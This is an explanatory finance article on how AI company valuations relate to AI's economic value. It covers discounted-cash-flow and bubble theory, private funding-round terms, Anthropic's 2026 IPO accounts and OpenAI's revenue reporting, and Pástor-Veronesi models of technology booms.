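# How well AI company valuations track the value AI produces

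## What a share price claims and what counts as value

AI company valuations are the prices that investors put on businesses that develop AI models, rent out the computing power behind them or make the chips. In May 2026 investors valued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at $965 billion and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at roughly $852 billion, according to The Irish Times' *The AI bubble question* (2026). The "Magnificent Seven", large American technology companies including the chip maker Nvidia, had a combined market capitalisation (share price times number of shares) of $23.7 trillion in mid-August, according to *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026) by Aswath Damodaran, who teaches valuation at New York University.

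Much of the profit that would justify AI companies' share prices is still years away. Some people consider the prices a reasonable bet on a very large market, while others think they are higher than the companies' earnings could ever support. Shareholders may also lose money on a technology that leaves most other people better off, or markets may still underrate AI. Judging between these views requires knowing what goes into a share price and which of several things a speaker means by "value".

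### From future cash to a price today

A share entitles its owner to part of the cash that a company pays out, now and in the future. Financial economists start from the rule that asset prices "should equal expected discounted cashflows" (Cochrane 2011, *Discount Rates*). "Expected" means the probability-weighted average of possible outcomes, so a company with a one-in-ten chance of earning a fortune and otherwise nothing still has a positive value. "Discounted" means that later cash counts for less, because the investor could have put the money elsewhere in the meantime and because the cash may never arrive. The discount rate is the yearly return that investors demand for the wait and the risk. At 9%, $100 due in one year is worth $91.74 today, and $100 due in ten years is worth $42.24. A company's fundamental value is the sum of all its expected future payments, discounted in this way.

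When the cash grows at a constant rate for ever, the endless sum has a short answer. Each year's payment, once discounted, equals the previous year's multiplied by (1 + growth rate) / (1 + discount rate). If growth is slower than the discount rate, that fraction is below one, the terms shrink, and they add up to:

price = next year's cash flow / (discount rate − growth rate)

Textbooks such as OpenStax's *Dividend Discount Models (DDMs)* call this the Gordon growth model. Suppose a company will pay its owners $100 billion next year and investors demand a 9% annual return.

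| Growth for ever | Value today | Value ÷ next year's cash | Part of the value from cash after year ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $1.67 trillion | 16.7 | 57% |
| 4% | $2 trillion | 20 | 63% |
| 5% | $2.5 trillion | 25 | 69% |

Next year's cash is the same in every row, but adding two percentage points of growth raises the price by half. The discount rate matters just as much. At 4% growth, cutting it from 9% to 8% also raises the value from $2 trillion to $2.5 trillion. Even for a company that already pays out $100 billion a year, most of the value comes from cash more than a decade away, which nobody can observe.

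The formula does not fit a company whose sales double every year, because nothing can outgrow the whole economy forever. For such companies, analysts forecast the cash year by year, discount each year's cash separately, and add a "terminal value" for everything after the forecast ends. Wang and Chen (2026) describe this method for AI in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* and stress that only the cash left after costs counts. For data centres, those costs include the building, the ageing of the equipment, power and cooling. For model developers, they include running the models for customers, and the forecast must also allow for customers who leave.

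An investor can also work backwards from a price to the revenue it requires. Damodaran did this in August 2026, when the rumoured price for Anthropic's IPO (its first sale of shares on a public exchange) was $2 trillion. He assumed a generous after-tax operating margin of 30% and a discount rate of 10%. On those assumptions, Anthropic would need revenue of close to $1.2 trillion a year if the AI market matures in ten years, and close to $2 trillion if it takes fifteen. A longer wait raises the required revenue because investors could be earning returns elsewhere. At 10% a year, $2 trillion would grow to about $5.2 trillion after ten years and $8.4 trillion after fifteen, and Anthropic's shares would have to match that growth.

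A price can also rise with no change in expected cash, if investors come to accept a lower return. For the American stock market as a whole, this seems to be the usual reason for high ratios of price to dividends. Cochrane found that, from 1947 to 2009, high ratios preceded low returns over the next fifteen years but did not precede faster dividend growth. Cash matters more on other measures. *The sources of stock market fluctuations* (Cochrane, 2015) finds that news about cash flows accounts for about half of the variance of one-year returns and for all of the variation of prices in the long run. These results describe a whole market, and a single young company may well behave differently, but they are a reason not to treat a high price as proof that growth is coming.

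### Bubbles and the joint-test problem

Economists define a bubble as the part of a price above fundamental value. Brunnermeier (2008), in *Bubbles*, adds that people pay it because they believe they can resell the asset at an even higher price. Suppose a share has a fundamental value of $100 and trades at $120. The extra $20 earns no dividends, so a buyer who wants 9% a year must expect it to grow to $21.80 next year and to about $47 in ten years. If buyers think the bubble has a 10% chance of bursting each year, it has to grow by about 21% each year it survives.

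It is hard to explain why sensible people would buy into a bubble. If everyone knows the last day of trading, nobody overpays on that day, because there is no one left to sell to. So nobody overpays the day before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. *Why Bubbles Occur* (2025), a review from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, explains that when traders hold different beliefs, whether rational or not, they may knowingly overpay if they expect to find a more optimistic buyer. Something like this happened in the internet boom. Brunnermeier cites evidence that hedge funds, among the most sophisticated investors, held unusually large amounts of highly priced technology stocks between 1998 and 2000.

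In ordinary speech, a bubble is a steep rise in prices followed by a crash. Shiller (2014) prefers to define it psychologically, as a "social epidemic" in which news of rising prices draws in more buyers. Eugene Fama, the economist most associated with the idea that prices reflect available information, uses the word for an irrational rise that implies a predictable fall, and he doubts that anyone can identify one in advance.

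*Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) tests that doubt. It identifies 40 cases since 1928 in which the shares of an American industry more than doubled in two years and beat the market by over 100 percentage points. In 21 of them, the shares then fell by at least 40% within two years. Average returns across all 40 were close to the market's, so Fama was right about averages. But the risk of a crash rose with the size of the gain over the market, from 20% after a 50% gain to 53% after a 100% gain and 80% after a 150% gain. In the industries that crashed, prices peaked on average six months after they first met the criteria, and were by then 30% higher. A steep rise in AI shares is therefore a decent warning of a crash, but poor evidence on its own that the shares are overpriced.

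Showing that a company is mispriced requires knowing what it is worth, which leads to what Fama calls the joint hypothesis problem. Any test of whether a price is right must also assume a model of the right price, and when the two disagree, either may be wrong. If the company in the earlier example, with $100 billion of cash, trades at $2.5 trillion, an analyst who expects 4% growth and uses a 9% discount rate will find a bubble of $500 billion. Another who expects 5% growth will find none, and neither will a third who expects 4% growth but thinks 8% is enough reward for the risk. The price alone cannot show which of them is right. In *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?*, an interview with Walker, Fama described market efficiency and models of risk as "joined at the hip" and said that one basically needs a lifetime of data to test such a model, whereas the AI boom that began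 with ChatGPT is four years old.

Someone who says the market has priced AI correctly also relies on a model of growth and risk, and has no better proof of that model than someone who says the price is wrong. Wang and Chen accept that they cannot avoid this problem. They suggest measuring the gap between the price and a modelled value, and taking it seriously only where it persists and widens alongside other signs, such as weak sales and extreme optimism. Working backwards from the price to the sales it implies is perhaps more useful, because it does not require deciding the right price first. The question then becomes whether Anthropic could plausibly sell $1.2 trillion of services a year, which ordinary business evidence can help answer.

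### Four meanings of "value"

People who argue about whether AI is "worth it" often have different quantities in mind:

- AI capability: which tasks the models can do, and how well.
- Benefit to users: what the product is worth to them beyond what they pay, which economists call consumer surplus.
- Measured output: the goods and services that statisticians record in gross domestic product (GDP), mostly at the prices people pay.
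- Profit to shareholders: what the sellers keep after costs.

Only the last of these enters the price formula. The others affect a share price only by changing expected profit, and they don't necessarily move it in the same direction.

A hypothetical company sells an AI tutor to 1,000 households. Each household would pay up to $1,000 a year, the company charges $600, and serving a household costs $200. A year later, the tutor has improved so much that each household would pay up to $1,500. But a rival has built an equally good tutor on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so the company cuts its price to $250 to keep its customers.

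| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (exam questions the tutor answers correctly) | 70% | 90% |
| Benefit to users | $400,000 | $1,250,000 |
| Household spending, as it enters GDP in current dollars | $600,000 | $250,000 |
| Profit to shareholders | $400,000 | $50,000 |

As the technology improved, users gained three times as much from it, but recorded spending fell by more than half and profit fell by seven-eighths. (Statisticians try to correct GDP for changes in price and quality, but they can easily miss an improvement like this.) Value capture, the share of the total benefit that sellers keep as profit, fell from 50% to about 4%. Much of the dispute over the prices of real AI companies depends on how large that share is for them, which is an empirical question.

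Profit can also rise when the technology does not improve. If the rival closes and the company raises its price to $900, profit rises to $700,000 and the benefit to users falls to $600,000, even though the tutor is the same. So an impressive new model is not in itself a reason to buy its maker's shares, and a fall in those shares does not show that the model is useless. Wang and Chen make the same point about whole technologies, arguing that one can transform the economy and still attract more capital than it will ever repay.

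### Why a private valuation differs from a market price

A listed company's market capitalisation comes from continuous trading among many buyers and sellers. Anthropic's $965 billion valuation came from a funding round, in which a private company sells new shares to a limited group of investors at a negotiated price. This figure, called the post-money valuation, is the price of one new share multiplied by the company's total number of shares.

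The new shares are usually a small part of the company. In February 2026 Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion (Fortune, *Anthropic's $380 billion valuation vaults it next to OpenAI, SpaceX among largest*, 2026), so the buyers of about 8% of the company set the price used to value all of it. Some of those buyers had other business with Anthropic. The round included part of a planned investment by Nvidia and Microsoft, under a deal that would eventually commit Anthropic to buying some $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. Outsiders who thought the price was too high had few ways to bet against it. In public markets a sceptic can often sell short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. Brunnermeier describes models in which prices become too high because pessimists cannot do this.

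The new shares may also carry better terms than the old ones. Investors in start-ups typically receive preferred shares, which are paid out before common shares (held mostly by founders and employees) and can be converted into common shares if the company does well. Multiplying the price of the new shares by the total number of shares can therefore greatly overstate the company's value. In October 2014 the payments company Square sold 9.7 million preferred shares at $15.46 each, which implied a valuation of $6 billion for all 388 million shares. But the contract promised the new investors at least $15.46 a share if another company bought Square and at least $18.56 in an IPO, ahead of everyone else, and no other share carried that promise. *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev, 2017 working paper) estimates that the whole company's fair value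 was $2.2 billion. When Square went public at $9 a share, a year after the sale, the new investors received extra shares to make up the guaranteed amount.

*Squaring venture capital valuations with reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020) estimates the fair value of 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. Gornall and Strebulaev used each company's legal filings to work out what every class of share would receive across a range of possible outcomes, then solved for the company value at which the newest shares were worth what investors had just paid. In the published version, reported valuations were on average 48% above fair value, and for 14 companies they were more than double fair value. According to the abstract of the 2019 version, common shares were overvalued by 56%, and 65 of the 135 companies fell below $1 billion after the correction.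 In that version, 15% of the companies had guaranteed recent investors a return in an IPO, and 30% had ranked them ahead of all other investors.

A company's headline valuation can rise while the company loses value. In August 2008, after failed rocket launches and during a financial crisis, SpaceX raised money at a valuation 36% above its previous one by promising the new investors twice their money back if the company was sold. Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that SpaceX's fair value had fallen by 67%.

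The overvaluation found in this study varies too much to justify cutting the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic by a third. It depends partly on the valuation model. In the working paper, the median overvaluation was 37%, and other assumptions moved it between 23% and 48%. The contract matters even more. Uber had given its latest investors few extra rights, and its headline valuation was only 12% too high. A lab that investors are competing to fund has little need to offer generous guarantees, so its gap may be nearer to Uber's than to Square's, but news reports of funding rounds rarely include the terms. The method also assumes that the price of the newest shares is correct, so it removes the effect of special rights but not any excess optimism among the people who bought them.

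## What AI companies are worth and what they earn

Until November 2026, anyone comparing a leading AI lab's valuation with its earnings had to rely on funding rounds and leaks. Anthropic's IPO then gave it a daily market price and published accounts. OpenAI is still private, and most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from press reports.

### Anthropic's IPO

In the weeks before Anthropic's IPO, some investors had floated a valuation of $2 trillion. On 10 November the company proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share, which would value it at up to $1.4 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*). Strong demand allowed it to go above that range, and on 18 November it set the price at $83. Anthropic and a few existing shareholders sold 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, the largest IPO in history. The shares opened the next day at $111.50,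 34% above the IPO price (Euronews, 2026, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*), and closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

The banks running the sale later used their full option to buy another 147 million shares at $83, which raised the IPO total to $93.5 billion. Anthropic also sold $26.0 billion of non-voting shares at the same price to the chip companies AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Nvidia and TSMC, and to Google and Microsoft (Anthropic, 2026). News reports therefore give $81.3 billion, $93.5 billion or $119.5 billion for essentially the same event.

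At the first day's close, buyers in the original $81.3 billion sale had gained nearly $14 billion, which could suggest that Anthropic had priced the shares too low. A week later the shares looked overpriced, and they fell as low as $73.85 before recovering to close at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). On 3 December they traded at around $119.

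### One share price, two valuations

On 3 December, 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) put Anthropic's market capitalisation at $1.57 trillion, with the shares at $118.86. The same day, ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) put it at nearly $2.2 trillion, with the shares at $122.14. The valuations differ by 40%, although the share prices differ by only 3%, because the two outlets counted different numbers of shares. Dividing each valuation by its share price gives about 13.2 billion shares for the first and 18 billion for the second.

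The smaller number covers only existing shares. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) found 13.09 billion of them in the company's filing of 10 November, before Anthropic enlarged the sale. A "fully diluted" count would also include shares like the 1.77 billion that option holders could buy and the roughly 1.07 billion promised to employees who had not yet earned them. Together, these account for about 2.8 billion of the 4.8 billion difference, and the rest presumably comes from other rights to receive shares.

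| | Share price | Value of existing shares | Fully diluted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO price, 18 November | $83.00 | $1.10 trillion | $1.49 trillion |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $1.47 trillion | $2.01 trillion |
| First close, 19 November | $97 | $1.28 trillion | $1.75 trillion |
| Low of the following week | $73.85 | $0.97 trillion | $1.33 trillion |
| Close, 30 November | $106.45 | $1.41 trillion | $1.92 trillion |
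| During trading, 3 December | $118.86 | $1.57 trillion | $2.14 trillion |

Most of the headline figures fit one column or the other. AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) gives a fully diluted figure of $1.5 trillion, while *Anthropic’s $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills* (Cirrone and Chu, 2026) gives $1.3 trillion, which matches the value of the existing shares at the first day's close. Comparing the two figures directly would wrongly suggest that Anthropic lost $200 billion in value on a day when its shares rose by 17%.

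The diluted figure is closer to the valuation that future profits must justify, because employees and option holders will share in those profits. But it is somewhat too high, because option holders have to pay for their shares. An option to buy a share for $20 when it trades at $119 is worth about $99 if exercised today, but the diluted figure counts it as $119.

The value of the existing shares rose by about $600 billion between the low in late November and 3 December. Investors had the same published accounts throughout, for the quarter that ended in September, so the rise must have come from changes in their expectations or in the return they demanded.

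### Sales and operating profit

Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, shows revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). An amended version added third-quarter results. The table uses figures from Nolan's reports and Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The operating result is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest, tax and changes in the value of financial contracts.

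| 2026 | Revenue | Growth over previous quarter | Operating result | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | more than 100% | −$1.7 billion | −13% |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | 144% | +$1.0 billion | 19% |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | 47% | −$0.6 billion | 15% |

Growth of 47% in three months was a sharp slowdown, though it would be extraordinary for almost any other company of this size. Sales growing at 47% a quarter would multiply by 4.7 in a year, compared with 35 at 144% a quarter, a rate no company could sustain for long at this scale.

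Anthropic gave two main reasons for its third-quarter operating loss. It had spent $5.0 billion on computing capacity under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its multi-year ones, and it had recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. Without the donation charge, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The cost of short-term computing is harder to exclude, because avoiding it would have meant committing years ahead to capacity that Anthropic might not need. If multi-year contracts had been a third cheaper (an invented figure), they would have saved the company about $1.7 billion. Anthropic has now made $895.4 billion of such long-term commitments.

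The adjusted margin excludes the donation charge and share-based pay. Adjusted profit for the third quarter was about $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue. This figure warrants some caution because employees would want more cash if they didn't receive shares, and issuing new shares dilutes other shareholders' stakes.

Prices also seem to be under pressure. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Revenue rose anyway because customers were using much more of the product. Customers Anthropic already had a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much (a "net revenue retention" of about 900%). But five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year. The company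 also estimated that 5% to 7% of this year's revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies.

### Why a rising valuation produces a loss

Anthropic reported net losses of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 and $23.3 billion for the third quarter, together about three times its revenue for those nine months. But its operating loss for the nine months was under $1.3 billion, and its operations generated $3.9 billion in net cash in the first half.

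Most of the difference comes from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a start-up whose shares are worth $10 each borrows $1 billion and lets the lenders convert the loan into 100 million shares. Investors then become more optimistic and the shares rise to $50. The lenders' right to 100 million shares is now worth $5 billion. If the company carries the notes at their current value, it must raise the debt on its books from $1 billion to $5 billion and record the extra $4 billion as a loss, although no cash has left the company. If the shares later fell to $30, it would record a gain of $2 billion, even though its prospects had presumably worsened.

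The same thing happened to Anthropic on a larger scale. Its valuation more than doubled between February and May, and the increase in the value of its notes accounted for $72.4 billion of the first-half loss. Reuters' *Anthropic logged net loss of over US$80 billion in first half* (2026) also distinguished this charge from the cash costs of running the company. Anthropic recorded another such charge in the third quarter, which again made up most of the loss, although Stan calls the first-half charge a one-off. The charges stop only when the notes turn into shares or the company repays them.

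In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz regards the notes as "already de facto converted" and the company as profitable. He is right that the charge doesn't measure whether Anthropic sells its services for more than they cost. But the charge does reflect a real transfer from the other owners to the noteholders, who get shares for much less than they are now worth. The diluted share count already includes the effect of this transfer, so an analyst who uses that count and also subtracts the $72.4 billion counts the transfer twice.

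Whether the company is profitable depends on the period and the measure. It made an operating profit in the second quarter but an operating loss over the first nine months. It made an adjusted profit in both the second and third quarters.

### What multiple Anthropic trades at

A multiple is a company's price divided by its yearly sales or profit. Anthropic's multiple varies by a factor of about 15 depending on which recent year an analyst uses, while for most large companies the choice of year makes little difference.

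| Yearly sales | Amount | Multiple on existing shares ($1.57 trillion) | Multiple on diluted shares ($2.14 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year 2025 | $4.6 billion | 341 | 465 |
| Twelve months to September 2026 | about $35 billion | 44 | 61 |
| Third quarter of 2026 times four | $67.8 billion | 23 | 32 |

The first row is out of date, since Anthropic now sells more in a month than it did in all of 2025. The last row is the most useful for comparisons, but it is accurate only if Anthropic sustains its current sales for a year despite further price cuts and new models from rivals. The price is about 150 times annualized adjusted operating profit (the third quarter's figure multiplied by four). The unadjusted result was a loss, so it gives no meaningful multiple.

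At 23 or 32 times sales, Anthropic's price still depends almost entirely on future growth. Damodaran estimates that a price of $2 trillion, close to the company's diluted value in early December, requires about $1.2 trillion in yearly revenue in ten years. That is nearly 18 times annualized third-quarter revenue and implies average growth of about 33% a year. Anthropic has grown much faster than that so far, but it would have to maintain this pace while its revenue grew larger than any company's is today.

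Professional investors struggle with this step. At a conference in December, Nizar Tarhuni of the data firm PitchBook said it is hard to persuade buyers when 80% of a company's value lies in the terminal value. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Wall Street still can’t price AI*, reports that Tarhuni considers Anthropic a partial exception because it is growing so fast that investors can base more of their case on cash they expect in the second and third years.

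### OpenAI and the missing $20 billion

OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion. The Next Web reported both figures in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). On these numbers, OpenAI spent about $2.09 for each dollar of sales, while Anthropic, on its own adjusted measure, spent about 85 cents.

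The comparison is rough because each company decides what to leave out of its adjusted result, and they obtain computing power in different ways. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), Anthropic relies more on rented cloud capacity, whereas OpenAI more often buys chips and servers. Rent counts as a cost immediately. A company that buys a server pays at once but spreads the cost in its accounts over the years of use, so its operating loss can look smaller than the cash it is spending.

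OpenAI was valued at roughly $852 billion in May and has more recently set a target of $1.25 trillion, which EconoTimes describes as already reduced. A target is what a company hopes investors will pay, so it is weaker evidence than a completed sale. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $40 billion, which makes the May valuation 21 times sales and the target 31 times. The target multiple is almost the same as that of Anthropic's diluted shares, although OpenAI's losses are far larger. Investors who paid the target price would be betting that OpenAI's margins will improve a great deal or that its sales will grow faster.

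In September, news outlets widely reported that OpenAI had annualised revenue of $70 billion. Annualised revenue, or "run rate", usually means the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, published by Axios, put the figure at about $50 billion. Axios's sources said the $70 billion figure included an upward adjustment to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does.

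The dispute is about whether to report revenue gross or net. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a lab's model, and the cloud company keeps $20 and passes on $80. Under gross reporting, the lab records $100 of revenue and $20 of costs. Under net reporting, it records $80 of revenue. The lab receives the same cash and makes the same profit either way. American accounting rules limit the company's choice. It reports the full payment if it controls the service before the customer receives it, and only its own share if it arranges a sale by someone else. Two labs with different contracts can therefore follow the rules and report different revenue for similar business.

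A company's price-to-revenue ratio depends on how its revenue is measured, even when the business is the same. At the $1.25 trillion target, OpenAI's price is 25 times annualised revenue of $50 billion but 18 times $70 billion. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If they kept 20% of those sales (again an invented figure), switching to net reporting would cut Anthropic's revenue by about a tenth and raise its multiple from 23 to nearly 26. Comparing Anthropic's $17.0 billion quarter with OpenAI's $10 billion quarter therefore probably overstates Anthropic's lead, though the size of the adjustment depends on contracts that the companies do not publish in full.

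The direction of OpenAI's sales may matter more than the accounting. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and EconoTimes reports that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI maintains it is "rapidly growing". Two months is a short period, and annualised revenue averaged about $40 billion over the third quarter before reaching $50 billion at the end of it, so the fourth quarter can still show solid growth over the third even if monthly sales stay flat.

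### Chip makers, hyperscalers and SpaceX

The large listed companies that supply the labs also own parts of them. Just before the IPO, Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range* that Amazon and Google together stood to own over a quarter of Anthropic. At the price of 3 December, a quarter of the existing shares is worth about $390 billion. Google sells computing capacity to Anthropic, sells Anthropic's models to Google's cloud customers, and competes with Anthropic through its own Gemini models. It also bought more Anthropic shares in a private sale in November. Nvidia and other chip makers became shareholders in the same sale, and Anthropic's spending supports demand for their chips.

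These cross-holdings make it misleading to add up AI companies' valuations. Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, both belong to the Magnificent Seven. Their share prices already include whatever investors think their stakes in Anthropic are worth, so adding Anthropic's full value to the group's total counts more than a quarter of that value twice.

Changes in the value of investments can also distort profit multiples. The accounting that gave Anthropic a large loss can give its backers a gain, because an investor that carries convertible notes at their current value records a profit when the notes rise. In *Warum Anthropic 80 Milliarden Dollar Verlust flott wegrechnet*, the German newspaper FAZ connects such entries to the enormous sums technology companies use to finance one another. Such a gain lowers a hyperscaler's price-to-profit ratio even though the company has not sold any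 more cloud services. For a chip maker or a hyperscaler, operating profit is therefore a safer starting point than net profit, because it leaves out these changes in value.

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, also develops AI. Its IPO in June 2026 valued it at $1.77 trillion and was the largest ever until Anthropic's. Part of that valuation comes from rockets and satellite internet, so it measures what investors will pay for AI less directly than Anthropic's valuation does.

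## The view that high prices are a reasonable bet

Defenders of Anthropic's price, 23 to 32 times sales, argue that a fair chance of an enormous business is worth a lot today. Paying that much would be foolish if investors knew that Anthropic's growth was about to slow to an ordinary pace, but defenders argue that nobody knows this. The economist Nouriel Roubini, who warned of the 2008 financial crisis, argues in RealClearPolitics' *The AI Boom Is Not a Bubble* (2026) that people have vastly exaggerated the risk of an AI bubble. Five analysts rated Anthropic's shares a buy when trading began, with an average target price of about $116, according to Dina (2026), in *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading*. The technology companies that bought Anthropic shares privately in November made the same bet, although they also profit from Anthropic's spending.

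In February 2026, Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management and former finance professor, called the hyperscalers' spending on AI a "rational gamble". He compared it to drilling for oil, where a company may sensibly pay for a well that turns out dry. He accepts that these companies may be building too many data centres, but does not think this makes them overvalued (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘We’re not in a bubble yet’*). In the same article, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compares AI to the spread of personal computers and the internet.

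### Why uncertain growth raises a fair price

Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, finance professors at the University of Chicago, expressed this intuition mathematically. If a company's cash flow is certain to grow 10% a year, continuously compounded, it multiplies by e^(0.10 × 15), or about 4.5, over 15 years. If growth is instead equally likely to be 0% or 20% a year, the average growth rate is still 10%, but cash flow multiplies by 10.5 on average. It either stays the same or multiplies by 20.1, so compounding adds far more in the high-growth case than it takes away in the no-growth case.

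| Average multiple of today's cash flow | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10%, known for certain | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Growth of 0% or 20%, the same every year | 1.9 | 4.2 | 10.5 |
| Growth of 0% or 20%, drawn afresh each year | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.8 |

The last row shows that ordinary ups and downs add little. The uncertainty that matters is about a company's average growth over many years, which investors in a new technology know least about.

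The effect is even stronger in the Gordon formula, which divides the dividend by the gap between the discount rate and growth. The columnist Justin Fox gives an example in Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025). At a 10% discount rate, a share that pays $1 is worth $20 if growth is certain to be 5%. If growth is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, the share is worth $55.56. If investors put the chance of 9% growth at 40% instead of 50%, the value falls 16%, to $46.67.

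Some of this effect comes from the formula's assumption that growth lasts forever. *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (Pastor and Veronesi, 2004) gives an example in which a share trades at 50 times its dividend and investors discount future dividends at 20%. If growth is certain, it must be 18% to justify the price. If growth could lie anywhere in a range with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, an average of 13.06% is enough. But that range ends just below 20%, where the formula breaks down, and about 62% of the share's value comes from the 7% of cases in which growth exceeds 19%.

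Uncertainty about growth can make a high price look much less demanding. In Damodaran's slower case, Anthropic needs yearly revenue of close to $2 trillion in 15 years. If growth were certain, revenue would have to grow from $67.8 billion at 22.6% a year, continuously compounded. An even chance of no growth or 27.1% growth gives the same average revenue, with an average growth rate of only 13.5%. But the good outcome requires Anthropic to sell $3.9 trillion of services a year, several times the revenue of any company today. Uncertainty helps justify a high price most when a company is small, because it still has room to grow many times over.

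### The Nasdaq at its peak

Pástor and Veronesi (2006) answered the question in their title, *Was there a Nasdaq bubble in the late 1990s?*, with "Not necessarily". The Nasdaq, the exchange that listed most American technology companies, peaked on 10 March 2000, when its companies traded at 8.55 times book value (what their accounts show they own minus what they owe).

The 2004 working paper estimates how much uncertainty would justify that price. In one of its main examples, investors want the stock market to return 3 percentage points a year more than safe bonds. They expect Nasdaq companies to earn 3 points more on their book value than other companies, until competition ends this advantage after about 20 years. If investors are certain about the size of the advantage, the fair price is 4.87 times book value. If their uncertainty about it has a standard deviation of 3 points, the fair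 price rises to 7.41 times book value, and a standard deviation of 3.38 points gives the actual price.

Assuming enough uncertainty could explain any high price, so Pastor and Veronesi added a check. If investors are very unsure about long-run profits, each piece of news should change their estimates a lot, and prices should swing widely. An uncertainty of 3.38 points implies yearly volatility (the standard deviation of returns) of about 47%, while the calculation without uncertainty gives about 25%. Actual volatility was between 41% and 47%.

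This is decent evidence that uncertainty mattered, but it doesn't show that the price was right. Other pairs of assumptions fit equally well, such as 2 points for both the return investors want and the profit advantage, or 4 points for both. Amazon was harder to fit because an expected advantage of 4 points required so much uncertainty that it implied a share volatility of 147%, well above the 72% to 103% observed. Pástor and Veronesi could match both price and volatility only by raising the expected advantage to about 10 points. They claimed that irrationality was not needed to explain the prices, not that investors were fully rational.

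### A boom and crash without irrational investors

The second paper, *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009), tries to explain why the high prices in a bubble later fall. Its model starts with an economy that runs on an old technology. Someone invents a new one, which might make production either more or less efficient. Converting the whole economy at once would be too risky, so a few small companies try it and investors learn from their results.

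At this stage the risk is "idiosyncratic", meaning it hardly affects investors' total wealth. If the new companies fail, the rest of the economy carries on, so investors don't demand a much higher return for the risk. The uncertainty raises share prices for the reason given above, and good results raise them further.

Good results also make it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology. Once it has, a disappointment would hurt everyone's wages and investments at the same time. The risk is then "systematic", meaning investors can't escape it by owning many different shares, so they demand a higher return and the discount rate rises. Early on, better expected profits outweigh this effect, but near adoption the higher discount rate can matter more, and share prices can fall even though the technology has succeeded.

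The mathematics makes the reversal clear. Let σ² be the variance of investors' beliefs about the technology's benefit, γ their aversion to risk, and A a number that grows with the time remaining. Uncertainty then contributes the following to the logarithm of a new company's price:

- if the technology stays small: ½A²σ²
- once the whole economy adopts it: ½(1 − 2γ)A²σ²

When γ is 4, as in the paper's main example, the multiplier on A²σ² falls from +0.5 to −3.5. With the paper's other settings, the price is about 80% lower just after a narrow decision to adopt than just after a narrow decision not to, although the expected cash flow is essentially the same.

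Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 histories of an economy that could adopt a new technology. The economy adopted it in about 2% of them, and in those the new companies' price-to-book ratio typically rose and then fell. Across all 50,000 histories, investors earned on average what they had expected. The rise and fall appears only when someone selects the technologies that succeeded in hindsight, as historians of technology booms tend to do.

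### The test on American railways

Pástor and Veronesi tested the theory on American share prices from 1830 to 1861, when railways went from an experiment to the country's main form of transport. The network grew from 9,021 miles of track in 1850 to 30,626 in 1860. They dated large-scale adoption to around 1857, soon after the first railway bridge across the Mississippi.

The main measure was beta, which is how far a share tends to move when the rest of the market moves by 1%. If railway risk was becoming systematic, the beta of railway shares should have risen before adoption. It rose from about 0.2 in 1850 to about 1.8 in 1856, then fell to about 1.0 after 1857. Between June 1853 and October 1857, railway shares lost 58.3% and other shares lost 33.9%, which fits the prediction that both would fall but railway shares would fall further. Railway share prices fell from 24.9 times dividends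 in 1846 to 6.5 times by 1857.

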